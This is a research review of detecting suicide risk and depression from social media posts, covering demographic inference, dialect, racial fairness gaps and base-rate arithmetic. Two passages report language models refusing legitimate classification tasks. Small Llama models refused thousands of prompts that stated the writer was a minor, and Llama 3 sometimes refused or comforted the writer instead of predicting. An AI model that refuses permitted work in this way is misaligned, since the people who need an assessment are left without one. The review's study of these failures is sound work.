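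Researchers often have to infer these traits before they can match people on them, and distress may bias the inference. In van der Vegt's study of British adults, women used more pronouns than men. Mankarious and Zirikly found that people with anxiety or depression write "I" and "myself" more than others do. A program that infers gender from style could therefore label some distressed men as women, and researchers would then match them with female controls. No study here measures how often this happens.

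### Gender as an extra task

Benton and colleagues provide the most direct test of whether gender helps. They trained a neural network to predict nine things about each user's mental health at once, including suicide attempt, depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), with gender as a tenth task. All the tasks share the network's first layer, and each has its own small layer that turns the shared layer's output into a prediction.

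Conditions often occur together, so what the shared layer learns from one can help detect another. Rare conditions gain most, because the network can also learn from conditions with thousands of examples. The network can still train on users with missing labels, since each user updates only the parts for which a label exists. This was useful here because the researchers had annotated gender for just 1,101 of the 9,611 users.

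Bigger networks often do better whatever the training method, so Benton and colleagues compared their multi-task network with single-task networks that had the same number of parameters, and with logistic regression. For suicide attempt, the multi-task network reached an AUC of 0.848. At 90% specificity, its sensitivity was 56%, so it missed 44% of the users who had attempted suicide and flagged one in ten of those who had not.

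They then retrained the network with different sets of tasks to see which ones mattered. The table gives the AUC for four conditions. The scores for suicide attempt are a little lower here than in the main experiment.

| What the network learned | Suicide attempt | Anxiety | Depression | Bipolar disorder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This condition only | 0.810 | 0.777 | 0.749 | 0.552 |
| All the conditions | 0.833 | 0.786 | 0.772 | 0.743 |
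| All the conditions and gender | 0.835 | 0.813 | 0.769 | 0.752 |
| Logistic regression | 0.817 | 0.791 | 0.763 | 0.723 |

Training the network to predict the other conditions as well raised the AUC for suicide attempt by 0.023. Adding gender raised it by another 0.002, which means the network would correctly rank about two more of every 1,000 random pairs of a case and a control. It also raised the AUC for anxiety by 0.027 but lowered it for depression by 0.003. The gains from gender were not statistically significant for most of the tasks.

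The test cannot show how much gender helps detect suicide risk, because Benton and colleagues matched the controls by gender, so gender could not separate cases from controls directly. It could help only by changing how the network interprets other clues. Benton and colleagues also inferred the gender they used for matching, and they suggest that errors in it may have added noise. Only about one user in nine had a gender label, so the network had little data to learn gender from. However, it had the same few labels for every condition, and they were enough to improve anxiety detection.

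Making gender an extra task rather than an input matters for privacy, because researchers then need gender labels only during training. Afterwards, the network can screen users without being given their gender or having to output a guess. When a trait is an input, someone has to supply it for every person the program screens. *Monitoring Depression Trend on Twitter during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) used traits as inputs. Other software guessed gender and one of four age bands from each user's photo, username and profile description. It produced a guess for 98% of users, and the depression model used these guesses alongside the text.

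### Screening people who agree to it

In 2018 Qntfy, a Boston company that designs mental health software, published a test on posts written before suicide attempts. It got the dates of the attempts from questionnaires filled in by people who had donated their social media data through the website OurDataHelps.org, and from public posts in which other people mentioned the date. Qntfy found 547 people who had attempted suicide and could date the attempt to at least the month for 418 of them.

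For each of these 418 people, the researchers collected up to six months of posts from before the suicide attempt and found a control of the same gender and about the same age. They sometimes had to estimate age and gender from text for people who had not donated their data. The final set had about 395,000 posts, half from each group.

A neural network scored each post for the likelihood that its writer would later attempt suicide, and the program combined the scores for each person. At 90% specificity, the program identified between 70% and 85% of the people who later made an attempt, depending on how many months of posts it used. The company estimated that if 6% of a screened population later attempted suicide, about a third of the people flagged at that setting would make an attempt.

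The program did about as well when the researchers left out the last 90 days before the attempt and used only the 90 days before that. Qntfy concluded that the program was detecting a lasting tendency rather than an approaching crisis, which fits the worry about Benton's attempt label. The company preferred this, arguing that helping someone months ahead is cheaper, safer and more useful than responding during a crisis.

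Gender seemed to have little effect on the result. Women, most of them aged 18 to 24, made up 78% of the data, yet the program was only slightly less precise for men. But the data included few people over 30, and the study did not look at race or ethnicity. Almost everyone in the data had also survived their attempt long enough to write about it.

Qntfy begins its argument about privacy by comparing how many people each screening design could reach. A doctor could offer screening to patients, who would consent to it and let the doctor see the result. People could choose to have alerts sent to friends or family. Or a service could scan everyone's public posts unless they objected, and only this design could find people who have never heard of the screening. The company pointed out that advertisers already use similar techniques and more data to infer personal traits from online behaviour,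 and asked why society should accept this for selling things but not for preventing deaths.

The paper left open whether scanning people without asking them is justified. It argued that this would require a precise enough detector and an effective way to help the people flagged, and its study had addressed only precision. It proposed starting with people who opt in, measuring whether the screening helps, and then using that evidence in a public debate on wider use.

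This is a reasonable order, but the company sells products related to mental health and paid for the research, so it has an interest in the outcome of the debate. Also, only 186 of the 547 people in the study had opted in by donating their data. The rest, about two thirds, had simply posted in public.

The numbers Qntfy cites also weaken the case for scanning everyone. Of the Americans who attempted suicide in one large study, 26.7% had not seen a mental health professional in the year before, but only 5.4% had seen no health professional at all. Voluntary screening in ordinary clinics could reach most of those who had not seen a mental health professional, if they accepted it and the clinics had time to follow up. This would be harder where people see doctors less often.

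### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Older suicide-risk detectors sometimes used demographic facts as supporting evidence, including age, gender, marital status and occupation (*Detection of Suicidal Risk on Social Media*, 2025). Recent work focuses more on timing and context. *RSD-15K* (Zheng, Tao and Zhou, 2025) is a dataset of risk-rated users that keeps the time of every post, so researchers can study how a person's risk changes. *Protective Factor-Aware Dynamic Influence Learning for Suicide Risk Prediction on Social Media* (2025) aims to predict the risk level of a person's next post rather than rate the current one. *Multi-Agent Causal Reasoning for Suicide Ideation Detection Through Online Conversations* (2026) accounts for the influence of other people in the conversation.

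Blum and colleagues tried to predict which users of the Kindertelefoon forum would later disclose suicidal thoughts or behaviour. The Kindertelefoon is a Dutch service for people aged 12 to 18. They trained a program to recognise such disclosures, which it did with an F1 of 0.96, and ran it on the whole forum. They then based each prediction only on what the user had written before their first disclosure. Of 7,540 users, 284 went on to disclose.

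The predictor found 71% of the users who went on to disclose, with a balanced accuracy of 0.73. One in ten of the people it flagged later disclosed, compared with about one in 26 of all users. Llama 3, a general language model from Meta, did much worse when simply asked to predict, with a balanced accuracy of at most 0.57. It sometimes refused to answer because of the subject or started to comfort the writer instead. It was a small model from 2024, though, and *Large Language Models in Mental Health* (2026), a review, describes a growing body of work that uses language models to detect depression and suicidal thoughts.

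The predictor's only information on age or gender came from the text. Blum and colleagues list sex among the risk factors for suicide in adolescents, but they also cite an analysis of 50 years of research which found that predictions from known risk factors are only slightly better than chance. That is a good reason to focus on what people write rather than who they are. Age was also unlikely to help much because everyone on the forum is supposed to be between 12 and 18.

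*Beyond Risk Prediction* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry in a 2026 competition held with the IEEE BigData conference. The competition supplied 1,635 posts from 153 people, each rated as "indicator", "ideation", "behavior" or "attempt". Teams had to predict the rating, quote the words that supported it, and identify which of 24 psychological and social factors the post expressed. Hu and colleagues tested their predicted ratings on people who were not in the training data and reached a weighted F1 of 0.81. Their average F1 on the factors was lower, at 0.56.

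Hu and colleagues' system uses only the text of a post and has no field for age, gender or dialect. It can still infer a sensitive attribute, because one of its 24 factors is trouble related to sexual orientation. A counsellor might find that label useful, but a platform that stored it would have a list of people who may be gay, with an estimate of each person's suicide risk, and some of the labels would be wrong. Hu and colleagues set a stricter cut-off for this factor and six others, which reduces the wrong labels but does not protect people who are labelled correctly.

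### Dialect as a missing input and a hidden clue

Searches of arXiv and the web found no study that uses the writer's dialect as an input to a suicide-risk detector. The medical literature may contain one, but until one is found, the claim that identifying dialect helps prevent suicide is unsupported.

The closest work, *A Novel Dialect-Aware Framework for the Classification of Arabic Dialects and Emotions* (2025), concerns emotion. It presents a way to build a list of emotional words for each dialect from text labelled by dialect. Such lists could help a program trained mostly on Egyptian posts, which would learn that *awi* ("a lot") makes a complaint stronger but might miss the Tunisian *barsha*, which does the same. If the dialect were identified, the program could use the right list. Training it on posts from both countries might work just as well, though, and would not require labelling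 anyone as Tunisian.

Dialect can also influence a detector unnoticed. Mankarious and Zirikly used a dialect classifier to describe their Arabic data and found mostly Egyptian, followed by Jordanian, Saudi and Palestinian. They sampled their controls at random from the same eight Reddit communities, without matching dialects. Two of the words that most clearly separated the suicide group from the controls were *wash*, which is how many Saudis say "what", and *adri* ("I know"), which is common in the Gulf. Both were rarer in the suicide group.

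One explanation is that few of the 36 people in that group were Saudi. A program trained on these data could then treat Saudi dialect as a sign of low risk. The program classified users with 73% accuracy, some of which may come from dialect. Its F1 of 0.67 is no better than the score for flagging everyone, because the test had equal numbers of cases and controls. Matching controls by dialect, as researchers already do by age and gender, would show how much of the accuracy depends on dialect.

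Dialect may have skewed mental-health classifiers in the United States. Amir, Dredze and Ayers (2019), in *Mental Health Surveillance over Social Media with Digital Cohorts*, found that their classifiers flagged Black and Hispanic Twitter users for depression and PTSD more often than White users, although official statistics show higher rates among White people. They suggest that classifiers trained mainly on White users' posts may be oversensitive to other communities' dialects. But they point out that the official figures may be too low for minorities, who have less access to care.

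### Estimating rates in a population

Amir and colleagues wanted to estimate how common depression and PTSD are in the United States, not to find individuals. Inferred traits have a clearer purpose here, because Twitter users are not a representative sample of the country. They picked users at random instead of searching for people who talk about mental health, and kept about 48,000 who lived in the United States. They used software to infer gender from names, and age band and ethnicity from posts.

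The classifiers flagged 30.2% of the users for depression, compared with 6.7% in the national statistics. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, since the official one counts only episodes of major depression. But if 6.7% were the true rate among these users too, the classifiers would have wrongly flagged at least a quarter of those without depression. Differences between groups may be more reliable than the totals, and the differences by age and gender resembled those in the national statistics.

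Amir and colleagues did not adjust their sample to match the US population, though that is the usual next step. Each group gets a weight equal to its share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Suppose that half of all adults are over 40 but only a fifth of a platform's users are, and that 30% of the younger users and 20% of the older ones are depressed. The raw estimate is 28%. Weighting the older users by 2.5 and the younger ones by 0.625 corrects it to 25%.

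This weighting works only if the ages are right. If software puts people on the correct side of 40 only 70% of the time, most of the users it labels as older are actually under 40, and the two groups look much more alike than they are. The weighted estimate is then 27.7%, so nearly all of the original error remains. The age classifier that Amir and colleagues used had an average F1 of 0.28 across five age bands, and the ethnicity classifier had 0.41.

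In *Correcting Sociodemographic Selection Biases for Population Prediction from Social Media* (2019), researchers found that standard weighting with estimated traits made their predictions worse, and they looked for better methods. Mangalik, Eichstaedt and colleagues built on that work in *Robust language-based mental health assessments in time and space through social media* (2023). They scored depression and anxiety for 2 million American Twitter users in 2019 and 2020 from the words in their posts. They gave more weight to groups underrepresented on Twitter, whose users are younger, more educated and more often male than other Americans.

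They compared their weekly national averages for 2020 with Gallup surveys. The correlation between the anxiety scores and reported worry was 0.68, but between the depression scores and reported sadness it was only 0.39. Agreement was weaker for single counties, where there are fewer users to average. Estimates like these could show a health department where distress is rising, without anyone having to act on a guess about a particular person. Neither study estimated suicide rates, so we don't know whether the method would work for something that much rarer.

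### Deciding what help to offer

Even if traits don't make detection more accurate, they could help match a flagged person with suitable support. A 14-year-old may need a service for young people, and a helpline is useful only if it takes calls from where the person is and answers in a language they speak.

Much of it needs no author profiling either. Ordinary software recognises the language of a post, and platforms often have a record of which country a user is in. Dialect is a poor substitute for location, since someone who writes in Tunisian Arabic may live in Marseille, where a helpline in Tunis is little use. Dialect could help match a user with a counsellor who speaks the same way, but the service could also ask the user which dialect they speak.

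Of the three traits, age is the most useful to know and the one software guesses least accurately. The winning system in the Arabic competition put 41% of users in the wrong age band. An adult sent to a children's helpline loses time in a crisis, and a child shown only adult services may not call at all. Listing both kinds of service in the message avoids the need to guess. The problem hardly arises on the Kindertelefoon's forum, because young people choose to go there knowing it is for their age group.

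## How detection errors differ between groups

A detector can work well on average and still fail a minority. Suppose that of 1,000 people at risk, 900 belong to one group and 100 to another, and that the detector finds 84% of the larger group and 44% of the smaller one. Its overall sensitivity is 80%, but it misses more than half of the smaller group. Developers need separate results for each group to see this gap, and most mental-health datasets don't record race or ethnicity. The most detailed evidence on differences between groups comes from research on depression, which is related to suicide risk but distinct from it.

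### A sign of depression among White users only

People with depression tend to write "I" and "my" more often than others do, perhaps because low mood turns attention inward, and many detectors rely on signs like this. Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) tested whether these signs hold for Black Americans as well as White Americans in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*.

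Rai and colleagues recruited adults who stated their race, shared their Facebook posts and filled in the PHQ-9, a nine-question measure of depression. Far more White people than Black people took part, so the researchers matched the two groups by gender and age band, which left 434 people in each. Three quarters were women, the average age was 38, and the typical participant had written between 12,000 and 15,000 words.

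Among White participants, the use of "I" rose with depression. Black participants used "I" more overall, but their use of it did not change with depression. In the sample as a whole, 23 groups of related words expressing negative emotion were associated with depression. Five of these, including words about worthlessness, self-criticism and feeling like an outsider, were associated with depression only among White participants. For the other 18, race made no significant difference, so some of the language of depression may be common to both groups.

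Rai and colleagues then trained one model on White users' posts and another on a similar amount of text by Black users. The table shows the correlation between the predicted and actual depression scores of people outside the training data, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

| Model trained on | Tested on White users | Tested on Black users |
|---|---|---|
| White users' posts | 0.39 | 0.13 |
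| Black users' posts | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The correlation of 0.39 for White users accounts for about 15% of the variation in depression scores, and the correlation of 0.13 for Black users for less than 2%. Suppose a service tries to find the most depressed tenth of each group by flagging the tenth with the highest predicted scores. If predicted and actual scores both follow a bell curve, it will find about 26% of the people it is looking for among White users and 14% among Black users, compared with 10% if it picked people at random.

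The usual remedy is to collect more text from the neglected group, but here the model trained on Black users did no better for them than the model trained on White users. A flaw in the PHQ-9 questionnaire is another possible cause, but Rai and colleagues consider this unlikely because earlier studies found that it measures depression the same way across racial groups.

### Disputed explanations

Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in Black people's language, or may show in features the study did not examine, such as other kinds of words, tone of voice or speed of speech. In Penn Medicine's announcement of the study (Otto, 2024), Rai added that the models may need more data from Black people, or that stigma may keep Black people from showing signs of depression on social media.

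De Freitas (2024), in *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, attributes the apparent lack of linguistic markers to the use of Facebook posts. These posts are public, and many people avoid disclosing mental illness in public. Black people who expect prejudice have an extra reason to discuss it only in private. Posts are also short and give little context. De Freitas expects better results from text messages or therapy sessions and from newer language models, which were trained on far more varied text than BERT. He adds that a single result for all Black Americans may hide differences by education, income and cultural identity.

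Rai and colleagues had already acknowledged that their results might apply only to social media. The privacy argument is plausible, but they could not test it because they had no private messages from the same people.

Wang (2024), in *Large language models for depression prediction*, doubts the results because the model trained on Black users did better on White users (0.20) than on Black users (0.13), whereas models normally do best on the kind of data they trained on. Wang adds that the original paper leaves out details needed to explain this, such as the size of the training and test sets. But with only 434 people in each group, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. It could also arise if depression affects the same words in both groups, but less strongly among Black users. The model would then learn the right words from Black users' posts, where they are a weak sign of depression,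 and do better on White users' posts, where they are a stronger one. This explanation fits the small but statistically significant correlations among Black users better than the idea that their depression does not show in their writing.

Wang also objects that Rai and colleagues used BERT's outputs as fixed inputs instead of fine-tuning the model, although fine-tuning usually works better. A fine-tuned model might find signs that this one missed, so it is too early to conclude that there are none.

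*Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (Junias, Kini and Chaspari, 2025), a later study relevant to both letters, used transcripts of clinical interviews, where people speak in private and say more than they would in a post. It compared a fine-tuned relative of BERT, already trained on texts about mental health, with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that was given one labelled example. The table shows balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 0.5.

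| Group | Fine-tuned model | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Hispanic | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| White | 0.75 | 0.66 |

GPT-4o-mini did best on African American participants, the reverse of the pattern on Facebook. De Freitas would predict this, but the dataset includes only 9 African American and 3 Hispanic participants with depression, so one or two people could change the figures a great deal. The study also changed both the setting and the kind of model, so it is unclear which mattered more. The fine-tuned model still found only 46% of the depressed African American participants, compared with 71% of the White ones, so private interviews alone did not remove the gap.

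### Who is in the training data

Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze examined two widely used Twitter datasets in *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* (2021). The smaller has 475 users who said they had been diagnosed with depression, and the larger has 1,400, with an equal number of controls in each. The larger comes from the collection that Benton and colleagues used for their network.

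Aguirre and colleagues combined estimates of who uses Twitter in the United States with national depression rates to work out the expected demographics of the two datasets. By that measure, both had too many women and White people and too few Hispanic people. The training part of the smaller dataset contained no Hispanic men.

One study trained a classifier on each of two datasets and calculated F1 for each group, treating Asian, Black and Hispanic users together as people of colour because there were few of them. In the smaller dataset, women of colour had by far the lowest score, 0.41, compared with 0.77 for White women and 0.76 for men of colour. In the larger one, women of colour had the highest score and men of colour the lowest.

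| Group | All the data | Groups in proportion to US depression rates | Equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Women of colour | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| White men | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Men of colour | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

Each classifier failed one group badly, and nobody could have predicted which group from the other dataset. Aguirre and colleagues conclude more broadly that the classifiers do worse on people of colour, but the results reversed between datasets, so they support only the narrower conclusion. In a very small group, a few unusual users can also decide the score.

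The two right-hand columns show the results after the researchers rebalanced the larger dataset. Training on groups in proportion to US depression rates raised the score for men of colour by 11 points and lowered the other three groups' scores by 4 to 9 points. Training on equal-sized groups gave the smallest differences in error rates, but mostly because the detector got worse for everyone except men of colour. Their score rose by 3 points, while the scores for White women and White men each fell by 15. Some of that loss probably comes from having less training data, since balancing the groups means leaving users out.

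The error rate remained higher for people of colour even when the researchers drew equal numbers from each group, so unequal numbers were not the only cause. Performance for small groups kept improving after the researchers had used every member of those groups and were adding only people from other groups, so at least some signs of depression are shared.

The pronoun results match those from Facebook. In the smaller dataset, depressed people of colour did not use more first-person pronouns than controls did, and in the larger one the same was true of men of colour. The classifiers tended to do badly on these groups. Finding the same weakness on two platforms makes it less likely that Rai and colleagues' result was a quirk of their sample.

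### Giving the detector a person's group

Aguirre and colleagues found that adding gender and race as inputs had no significant effect on the detector's performance. Those inputs might have been expected to help if the same word means different things in different groups.

The arithmetic of a linear classifier explains why. Imagine one that uses only a person's rate of "I" words and a group marker, which is 1 for Black users and 0 for White users:

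score = b + w × (rate of "I") + g × (group marker)

The term g changes every Black user's score by the same amount, so it doesn't change how the classifier ranks Black users relative to each other. If "I" doesn't distinguish depressed Black users from the rest, adding g doesn't make them easier to tell apart. To give the word a different weight in each group, the classifier would need another term that multiplies the rate of "I" by the group marker. That term could stop the classifier from relying on a useless sign for Black users, but it wouldn't supply a better one.

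Another limitation is that Aguirre and colleagues inferred their gender and race labels from the users' words. The depression classifier already used those words, so the labels gave it little new information.

Group labels did help when researchers used them during training. Training normally reduces the average error, which can leave a high error for a small group. Junias and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model to reduce the error of whichever group had the highest error at the time, a method called worst-group loss. Sensitivity rose from 46% to 74% for African American participants and from 0% to 88% for Hispanic participants, but fell from 71% to 63% for White participants. The finished model does not need anyone's race as input. However, only 24% of the Hispanic participants it flagged were depressed, and the gain for that group involves three people.

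Junias and colleagues also tried penalising the model for differences in error between groups. The resulting model scored even higher on fairness but was much less useful. It found at least 98% of depressed participants in every group by flagging nearly everyone, and it correctly cleared only about 15% of those who were not depressed. Its fairness score was close to a perfect 1 because the score compares only sensitivity between groups. A fair comparison also needs specificity, since a detector that flags almost everyone will have high sensitivity in every group.

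### Auditing with guessed labels

Aguirre and colleagues could not ask the Twitter users for their race or gender because the datasets were anonymous. Instead, they used one classifier that had identified race correctly for 82.3% of people in its own tests and another that had identified gender correctly for 83.3%. Their audit of one kind of inference from text therefore relied on another kind that also made errors.

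Random errors in group labels make differences in a detector's sensitivity look smaller than they are. Suppose a detector finds 80% of at-risk people in the majority group and 50% in the minority group, and the majority makes up four fifths of everyone at risk. If the group labels are wrong for 17% of the at-risk people in each group, almost half of those labelled as the minority will belong to the majority. The measured sensitivity will then be 79% for the majority and 64% for the minority, a gap of 15 points instead of 30.

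Systematic errors in inferring race can bias an audit's result in either direction. A program that infers race from text relies on writing styles it associates with each group, so it may count a Black user who writes standard English as White. The audit then compares writing styles more than people. To reduce mistakes, Aguirre and colleagues kept only users for whom the race classifier was more than 95% confident, but these may be the users whose writing best fits the pattern. They also ran one check that used separate tweets to infer race and depression, and another that inferred race from users' names. The depression classifiers performed similarly each time, which is reassuring, but all three methods still rely on guesses about users' race.

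Aguirre and colleagues accept that race, gender and depression are sensitive attributes that someone could use to target people. They went ahead because companies were already selling software that monitors mental health, and without group labels nobody could check how it performed for each group. This is a strong argument for having some labels, but the check doesn't require labelling everyone a detector screens. Rai and colleagues asked volunteers for their race and for access to their posts, which produced better labels and let people refuse.

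A volunteer test set needs enough cases from each group to measure sensitivity accurately. If a detector's true sensitivity for a group is 80%, a test on 100 cases from that group will usually measure it to within 8 points. A test on 9 cases, the number of depressed African American participants in the interview data, can easily be off by 26 points. Testing for suicide attempts requires many more volunteers. If one volunteer in 50 had made an attempt, finding 100 cases in a single group would take 5,000 volunteers from that group.

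Most published tests fall far short of this. *Use and Performance of Language-based Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models*, a review of depression screening, lists ten studies. Four tested their models on data from a different source, and two reported the specific errors their models made. Four used the same interview collection as Junias and colleagues, and a fifth used an extended version of it. One of these reported an F1 of 0.99, but that score is almost no evidence of how well the model detects depression in Hispanic patients if the data include only three who were depressed.

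### Young people's jokes and slang

Errors also differ by age, partly because of how young people talk about self-harm. When a teenager exaggerates by writing "this homework is killing me", a detector that flags words like "killing" will raise a false alarm. If the detector is trained to ignore such exaggeration, it may miss someone who jokes about suicidal feelings that are real.

Qadir, Alsoubai and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Casual From Critical*, trained models on private Instagram conversations donated by 151 people aged 13 to 21. The data contained 2,019 labelled excerpts. The best model, a compact version of BERT, was 99% accurate at recognising whether a message contained talk of self-harm or suicide. When it also had to decide whether the writer meant themselves, meant someone else or was exaggerating, accuracy fell to 89%. Giving the model more of the surrounding conversation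 raised this to 91%.

Finding the topic is easy, but working out what the writer means is harder. The accuracy figures do not show whether the model mistook jokes for disclosures or disclosures for jokes. The first mistake leads to an unnecessary and perhaps embarrassing check, while the second leaves someone without help. The study also included no older adults, so it cannot show that detectors are worse for young people than for everyone else.

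Qadir and colleagues note that existing systems often ignore users' age and mental health history, which can lead to misclassification. Knowing a writer's age could help a detector interpret slang, but it could also cause the detector to miss serious messages it would otherwise flag. Suppose that a certain kind of message is serious one time in five when an adult writes it and one time in twenty when a teenager does. A detector that takes age into account will require stronger evidence to flag the teenager's message, so it will raise fewer false alarms among teenagers but miss more of those who are serious. The surrounding conversation is a safer guide because it provides evidence about the individual writer rather than teenagers in general.

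### Changing only the stated group

Language models may also treat two people differently when both write the same words. In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) tested eight models by adding a gender, ethnicity or age to a text and leaving the rest unchanged. They used two mental-health datasets, one of social media posts labelled by cause of distress and one of short messages labelled by everyday source of stress. *HALF* lists the second as a test of suicide-risk detection, but neither dataset records suicide risk.

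On the first dataset, every added description lowered the F1 of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. The loss was 2.4 points for "male" and 2.3 for "female", and ranged from 1.7 to 2.8 across all descriptions. Any added description seems to have disturbed the model, which is a fault but does not favour a particular group. The fairness score in *HALF* measures how far results move from those for the original text, so GPT-4.1 received 0.10 out of 1. Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from the same year, received 0.53, although its results differed between groups by almost as much, with a range of 0.8 points compared with 1.1 for GPT-4.1. Anyone choosing a model for a diverse population should compare the groups with each other as well as with the original.

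Age had a clearer effect on the second dataset. Stating that the writer was a minor lowered the F1 of the five larger models by 1.0 to 2.9 points, whereas stating that the writer was an adult changed it by less than 0.6. Two small Llama models lost about 35 points for minors, mostly because they refused to answer. One refused more than 6,200 prompts and the other more than 9,900.

These refusals probably come from safety training that makes a model avoid sensitive subjects with children. When the model is used as a detector, a refusal leaves the young writer without an assessment. Refusals are easy to notice, and a service could pass the message to a person, but a slightly worse judgement about a minor is hard to notice because it looks like any other answer.

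Mekky and colleagues' method changes only the writer's stated group and keeps the text the same, so it cannot find the problem that Rai and colleagues found. The detectors they tested on Facebook failed because depression showed up differently in different people's writing. A model could pass Mekky and colleagues' test and still miss most depressed Black users. Leaving out the stated group doesn't guarantee equal treatment either, since language models can infer a writer's gender or origin from the text.

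Telling a model to be fair has had mixed results. Junias and colleagues instructed GPT-4o-mini to avoid stereotypes and treat people equally. The gap in sensitivity between women and men shrank from 7 points to 3 with one example in the prompt, but balanced accuracy for men stayed at about 0.70, compared with 0.77 for women. The instructions did not consistently reduce the differences between racial groups.

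### Dialect, grammar and indirect speech

A sign of distress in one language may not be one in another. *Detecting depression of Chinese microblog users via text analysis* reports that "I" was not an important sign of depression on Weibo, a Chinese social network. The paper explains this partly by the fact that depressed users often left out the subject of a sentence. Chinese writers also use the first person to sound closer to the reader, so "I" need not be a sign of self-absorption.

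The same difficulty can arise between dialects of Arabic. The *n* at the start of the Tunisian *nhebb* ("I love") marks "I", but in standard Arabic and Egyptian an *n* there marks "we". Rai and colleagues found that people with higher depression scores used "I" more and those with lower scores used "we" more. A detector that had learned a similar rule from standard Arabic could therefore count a Tunisian's "I" as "we" and lower its estimate of that person's risk. This possible error follows from the grammar, but nobody has measured it, and a model trained on enough Tunisian text should avoid it.

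Research on the safety of Arabic chatbots offers a way to look for such errors. In *SalamahBench*, Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) wrote 8,270 harmful requests, including some about suicide and self-harm, in standard Arabic and in the Egyptian, Syrian, Saudi, Lebanese and Moroccan dialects. Because each request has the same meaning in all six versions, a change in a model's behaviour must come from the wording. They found that a model's results in standard Arabic did not predict whether it would become safer or less safe in dialect, or by how much. Overall scores could also hide a decline in safety in one category of harm.

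*SalamahBench* tests how chatbots answer harmful requests, not whether detectors identify people in distress. Detectors could fail differently, but the same method would be easy to apply to them. Researchers could have native speakers write the same messages, some expressing distress and some not, in several dialects, and compare the detector's scores across them. This would not require inferring any real user's dialect.

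People differ in how openly they express distress, so word-for-word translations of English messages would not be enough to train a filter for another language. Abdelnasser and colleagues note that Arabic speakers may refer to mental health indirectly or through euphemisms, which can cause both missed cases and false alarms in filters trained on translated text. De Freitas reports that many English-language apps similarly respond more appropriately to explicit statements about mental health problems than to vague ones. If members of one group are more likely to hint at distress than to state it, a detector tuned to explicit statements will miss more of that group's cases.

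### From depression to suicide risk

The depression results are relevant to suicide-risk detection because the two kinds of detector use similar data and methods. Benton and colleagues trained one network on both tasks, so if the signs of depression it uses work mainly for White users, its suicide-risk predictions could also be somewhat less accurate for other users. Developers therefore have good reason to test suicide-risk detectors separately by race, gender, age and dialect.

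Studies of depression detection cannot show how large the gaps in detecting suicide risk would be or which groups they would affect most, because many people with depression never attempt suicide and some people who attempt it are not depressed. The questionnaires also measure little about suicide directly. One of the nine questions in the PHQ-9 asks about thoughts of death or self-harm, but Rai and colleagues predicted the total score, to which that question contributes at most 3 of 27 points. The PHQ-8, which the interview study used, leaves that question out.

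In the US surveys that Aguirre and colleagues cite, women are almost 1.9 times as likely as men to be depressed. If a service used a depression detector to decide whom to contact about suicide, in a population with equal numbers of women and men, about 65% of the people it contacted would be women, even if the detector made no errors. Yet in high-income countries, men account for at least three in four suicide deaths. The mismatch would be smaller if the service aimed to prevent suicide attempts, which are more common among women.

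## False alarms and missed cases when the outcome is rare

A detector can score well in a study and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alert, because few of the people it screens are at risk. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who are true cases, follows from three numbers:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

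The top of the fraction is the share of the population that the detector flags correctly, and the bottom adds the share it flags by mistake. Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 users, 1,000 of them at risk, and a detector with 60% sensitivity.

| | Specificity 90% | Specificity 99% |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 600 | 600 |
| Missed cases | 400 | 400 |
| False alerts | 99,900 | 9,990 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.6% | 5.7% |

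At 90% specificity, a counsellor would have to contact about 168 people to reach one who is at risk, compared with about 18 at 99%. The figures in the second column are optimistic, because a program usually reaches a higher specificity by using a stricter cut-off, which lowers its sensitivity.

A program can look far better in a test set with many cases than in a population with few. Benton and colleagues' network found 56% of the users who had attempted suicide while wrongly flagging 10% of the others, a rate they call low. About one user in eight in their data was a case, so about 45% of flagged users were true cases. If one user in 1,000 were a case, that share would be 0.6%. Similarly, Qntfy's estimate that a third of the people it flagged would attempt suicide assumed that 6% of the screened population would do so. At one in 1,000, the share would be below 1%.

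The positive likelihood ratio, sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity), makes this calculation quicker. It measures how many times as likely a detector is to flag a case as a non-case. A flag multiplies the odds that a person is at risk by this ratio. In the first column the ratio is 0.6 / 0.1 = 6, so odds of 1 to 999 become 6 to 999.

### How a noisy trait shrinks the gain

Age, gender or dialect could help by identifying a group with a higher base rate. Suppose two groups of equal size have rates of 0.2% and 0.1%, and a program labels people's group correctly 82% of the time, whether or not they are at risk. Wrong labels mix the two groups, as with WHO's rates for men and women, so the rates become 0.182% among people labeled as the first group and 0.118% among those labeled as the second. The ratio between the rates falls from 2 to about 1.5.

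When the two groups are the same size, the gap between their rates is multiplied by (2 × accuracy − 1). At 82% accuracy, 64% of the gap remains, and at 60% accuracy, only 20% remains.

Even the full gap between the groups would do little to make the alerts more accurate. At 60% sensitivity and 99% specificity, the positive predictive value is 8.3% for both groups together. With perfect labels it would be 10.7% for the first group and 5.7% for the second, and with the noisy labels it is 9.9% and 6.6%. About nine alerts in ten are false in every case. If the platform screened only people labelled as the first group to save money, it would not screen 39% of those at risk.

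The direction of the gender effect also depends on the outcome, since men die by suicide more often but women make more attempts. Suppose women attempt suicide at twice the rate of men, and men die by suicide at twice the rate of women. A detector trained on attempts would give a woman twice the odds of a man who writes the same words. To predict deaths, it should give her half his odds, so its ratio of her odds to his would be four times what it should be.

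### Two guesses in a row

Some uses require two guesses to be right. Suppose a platform wants to send a special alert when a minor may be at risk. Its age program recognises 80% of minors, and its risk detector finds 70% of people at risk. If the errors are independent, both are right for 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of at-risk minors. Adding a third guess that is right 90% of the time, such as which country's helpline to show, would reduce this to about 50%.

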